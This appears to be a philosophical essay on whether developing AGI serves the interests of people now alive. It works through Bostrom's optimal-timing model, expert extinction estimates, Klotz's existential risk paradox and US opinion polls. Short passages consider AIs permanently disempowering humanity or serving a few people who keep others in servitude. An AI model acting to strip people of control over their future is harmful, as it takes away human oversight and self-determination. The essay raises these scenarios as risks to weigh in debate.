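If value depends on humans, the happiness of future machines is no reason to build them unless people would benefit from it or care about it. But AGI might greatly benefit people or kill them all, so someone who cares only about people still has to weigh those possibilities. There is a short argument, though, that such a person has nothing to fear.

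### Nothing to lose

*The AGI Optimist's Dilemma*, a post on an online forum, starts from two possibilities. If human welfare has objective worth, a superhuman intelligence should discover this and spare us, a hope that runs into the problem of the sand counter. If human welfare has no objective worth, there is a shortcut:

1. Human welfare has no objective worth.
2. People should worry about losing something only if it has objective worth.
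3. So people shouldn't worry about AGI destroying humanity.

The author thinks human welfare does matter, and uses the argument to suggest that people who fear AGI are unwittingly assuming it doesn't.

The second premise is the weak one. Suppose a woman is waiting to hear whether her husband's tumor is malignant. While she waits, she reads Mackie and becomes convinced that nothing is objectively good or bad. She still hopes the tumor is benign, and she isn't making a mistake, because she never loved her husband for his objective worth. One reader of the post made the same reply: "Our survival need not be 'objectively' important to be important to us."

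The argument might persuade someone whose concern for people rests on a belief in their objective worth. But that person would then have no reason to want AGI either, since curing diseases would matter as little as human extinction. And if there are no objective reasons, there is also none for the conclusion that we shouldn't worry.

### What AGI could do for people

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence if we consider only the people now alive, setting aside the huge number of possible future lives that dominated his 2003 argument. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. For example, it might regrow neurons lost to Alzheimer's. It could also make people much richer, help governments avoid wars, and counter new biological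 weapons.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill her, but refusing it isn't safe either. Likewise, everyone now alive will probably die within a century if nothing changes.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch goes well, people will keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year, for as long as they live. That gives them about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400, more years on average. If it goes badly, everybody dies at once. Let *x* be the chance of that. Launching increases people's life expectancy if

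(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

The limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 percent. Even if the gamble is better than doing nothing, waiting until the risk is lower could be better still.

### Is it worth waiting a year?

Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. After a year it will be 18 percent, but on Bostrom's assumptions 2.5 percent of people will have died by then. An average person's chance of reaching the long life is 0.80 if we launch now and almost the same if we wait a year (0.975 × 0.82, or just under 0.80).

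Bostrom's formula for the best wait, in years, is

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) ÷ (*m* − *n*)].

Here *p* is the risk today (0.2), *m* is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), and *n* is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The risk falls at rate *r*, which is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The formula gives 0.67 years, or about eight months.

This is probably much too short. A death rate of 2.5 percent would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. Bostrom's model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the same formula gives a wait of about eleven years, or somewhat less if we account for death rates rising as people age.

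The table shows how the best wait varies with the death rate and the risk, if the risk falls by a tenth each year. The middle row has Bostrom's own results, and the others come from putting different death rates into his formula.

| Yearly chance of dying before launch | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% | Risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** (roughly, a person in their mid-eighties) | Launch now | Launch now | 4 months |
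| **2.5%** (Bostrom's average) | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| **0.8%** (the world's actual death rate) | Launch now | 11 years | 19 years |

Age therefore matters a great deal. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects people to have with superintelligence. In terms of her own survival, she has almost nothing to gain from a launch until she gets older, and she does better to wait as long as the risk keeps falling.

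In Bostrom's model, the best wait before launch is longest when safety research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. Assuming his average death rate and a 20 percent initial risk, it is best to launch immediately if the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, because waiting achieves so little. The best wait is 2.6 years if the risk falls by half each year, and nine and a half months if it falls by 99 percent a year. If the risk never falls, launching is best even at a 95 percent risk, since a 5 percent chance of 1,400 years of life is worth 70 years on average, and people otherwise have only 40 left.

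If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best not to wait.

Bostrom advises moving quickly until AGI exists and then perhaps pausing briefly before deploying it widely, because researchers will learn most about safety when they have the real system to study. He warns that a badly run pause could drive the work underground or into the military, or become permanent. He says his calculations don't by themselves support any particular policy.

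### What the calculation leaves out

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Kulveit objected that the paper's calculation ignores much of what ordinary people care about, such as their children's happiness, the world not ending, and living in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to go slower, but concern for aging parents is a reason to go faster, so the two may roughly cancel out. He added that AI could help people understand the world better. But hardly anybody wants humanity to end, so there is no opposing preference to cancel out the desire for it to continue.

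Even a modest concern for the future greatly lengthens the wait before launching AGI. Another reader reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, and the wait rose from eight months to eleven years. These people could still expect to live another 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would have fallen from 20 percent to about 6 percent.

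The wait grows so much because delay shortens expected lives very little in this model. Even with Bostrom's high death rate, waiting three years would reduce the average person's expected life by only about 8 years out of some 1,120, and it would lower the chance that everybody dies to below 15 percent. So the eight-month answer is of very little use in deciding what people should do if they care about anything besides the length of their own lives.

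Most people seem to care about more than that. One critic suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, and was confident they would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations, whom they often leave with large debts. Both could be right, since people who put their own lives first may still be willing to give up a tenth.

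The same critic argued that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. Someone who counts only the interests of people alive at the time can accept this, because if we had never existed, we would not have missed anything. Anyone who thinks those generations would have done something terrible by taking that gamble must care about more than the interests of existing people.

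### What people could lose

The answer also depends on how likely extinction is, and experts disagree widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists some personal estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

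None of these figures is exactly the risk of launching superintelligence today. But if we treat them as that risk and keep Bostrom's other averages, the best wait is zero at 10 percent, about nine years at 50 percent, and twelve and a half years at 70 percent. So people who agree completely about what is valuable could still disagree about whether to hurry, because they estimate the risk differently.

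People could also survive but lose control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from the permanent collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any meaningful influence over their future and cannot regain it. Bostrom's risk figure covers only extinction. If AIs kept everyone healthy for 1,400 years but never let them decide anything important, this would count as a success in his calculation unless we assigned those years a lower quality. Whether such a life would be bad for people depends on what their interests are. A hedonist might see nothing wrong with it, while someone who thinks running your own affairs is part of a good life would see a serious loss.

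Another reader worried that AIs might obey a few powerful people, who could then keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Someone replied that there would be no economic reason to do this once machines did all the work better, and the reader answered that powerful people also enjoy dominating others. It is hard to say how likely this is, but Bostrom treats immediate death as the worst outcome in his calculation. Medicine that keeps free people alive for 1,400 years could also keep prisoners alive that long.

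If AGI could do every job, people might also lose their sense of purpose. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, notes that Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* argues that human life could still be meaningful without the need to work, but he suspects that most readers will find the book's scenarios repellent. People enjoy many things that machines do better, such as chess, but chess may not replace what a nurse loses when her patients no longer need her. That loss is real, though few people would want patients to stay ill so that nurses could feel useful.

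### Is general intelligence good for a species?

Bostrom and most of his critics agree that intelligence is enormously useful. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that the evidence supports this if usefulness is measured by how long species last. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years. Without anything like general intelligence, horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria have lasted for billions of years. When an asteroid wiped out most species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that could eat many kinds of food or shelter underground or in water. Klotz also cites a finding that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, partly because they have fewer young and raise them more slowly.

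Klotz's main argument is what he calls the "existential risk paradox":

1. General intelligence lets a species change its surroundings in powerful ways.
2. It creates these powers faster than it learns to predict and control their effects.
3. So it tends to endanger the species that has it, as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases endanger us.
4. AGI would have general intelligence too, so even AGI with good goals could create new dangers of this kind.

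The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weaker than it looks because Klotz compares a group of related genera with a single species, and *Homo sapiens* is too young to have lasted as long as either crabs or cyanobacteria. He admits that the record is too short to show that intelligence is harmful. A long-lasting species also isn't necessarily a fortunate one, and few people would swap places with a horseshoe crab even if its descendants were safe. Klotz accepts that intelligence may be valuable for other reasons, such as the understanding and beauty it makes possible.

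The paradox doesn't depend on crabs, which makes it more troubling. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch people face only the dangers that a healthy 20-year-old faces now. Suppose instead that AGI does what people ask, but the technologies it invents add a 1 percent chance each year that everybody dies. Life expectancy after the launch would then be about 93 years, not 1,400. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would fall from 97 percent to 57 percent, and the best wait in Bostrom's example would rise from eight months to nearly six years.

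Klotz says the most compelling objection to his view is that intelligence can prevent extinction, since only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid. He answers that humans have so far created dangers faster than they have learned to deal with them. This is a plausible worry about the last hundred years, but we can't tell from one species' experience whether AGI would continue the pattern or end it. Klotz concludes that people who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable, but not that AGI should be banned.

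### Other ways to help people

Even if AGI would be good for people, other work might deserve the effort more. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that if AI disasters are less likely than many people fear, there is a stronger case for working on poverty, global health or climate change relative to preventing those disasters. Similarly, the less likely AGI is to deliver cures soon, the stronger the case for spending money on treatments that already work.

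Some of the alternatives would also make it easier to wait for AGI. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that, within five years, we could slow age-related decline by 90 percent without AGI. It might then make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, when it would be much safer, because most people now alive could expect to live that long. Several readers thought he should have given a larger place in the main calculation to longevity research and to cryonics, the freezing of people when they die in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer, but noted that longevity research has been slow so far and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

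Making AGI safer also competes with making it arrive sooner. If a successful launch would end nearly all deaths, bringing it forward by a day would save about 170,000 lives. But a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk that AGI kills everyone would save 80 million lives on average, as many as bringing the launch forward by more than fifteen months. Someone who cares only about people now alive should therefore prefer safety research to faster development, unless reducing the risk by that much is much harder than bringing the launch forward by fifteen months.

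### What people want

So far the argument has mostly been about what would benefit people, which may not be what they want. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States (76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans), and only 8 percent thought too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

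Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation. A second survey, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), found almost the same share saying AI is moving too fast, 63 percent in February.

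Older people have the most to gain from faster AI development if Bostrom is right, but they seem less happy with the pace than younger people. YouGov (2026) found that 28 percent of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18 percent of older adults. A Fox News poll of registered voters found that those aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too fast.

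Bostrom expects mismatches like this and suggests several explanations. Older people may think AI is more dangerous than he does, or doubt that it will bring the benefits he describes. A grandmother may prefer a slower pace for the sake of her grandson. People may also care about future generations, or misjudge what would be good for themselves. The polls don't show which explanation is correct.

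How much weight the polls deserve depends on how value is tied to humans. If value lies in what benefits people, the polls are weak evidence, because people can be wrong about that, as sailors once were about citrus fruit. People know a lot about their own lives, such as how much they would mind losing their jobs, but few have special knowledge of how likely AI is to kill everyone or cure cancer.

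If value comes from what people care about, polls are more relevant, but they still don't settle whether AGI should be a priority. On a view like Street's, value depends on what each person would value on reflection, which a survey can't measure. O'Neill's emotivist judges by her own attitudes, so she doesn't have to defer to the majority either. The AP-NORC poll also covers only Americans, and its question was about the pace of AI in general, not whether people would accept some risk of extinction for a chance to live for centuries. For a realist, polls don't show what is valuable.

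The polls also matter if people have a right to decide what risks others take with their lives. Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. A realist can accept this too. A surgeon shouldn't operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably save her. The American pollsters didn't ask whether people consented, so the results don't amount to a refusal, but they give developers no grounds for assuming consent.

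Bostrom said in the online discussion that the surgery patient in his comparison presumably makes the final decision, and that calculations like his can help her choose. But a single decision about superintelligence would affect all eight billion people, who might reasonably disagree about when to develop it. A man of 86 might want it tomorrow, while his 20-year-old granddaughter might prefer to wait until it is safer.
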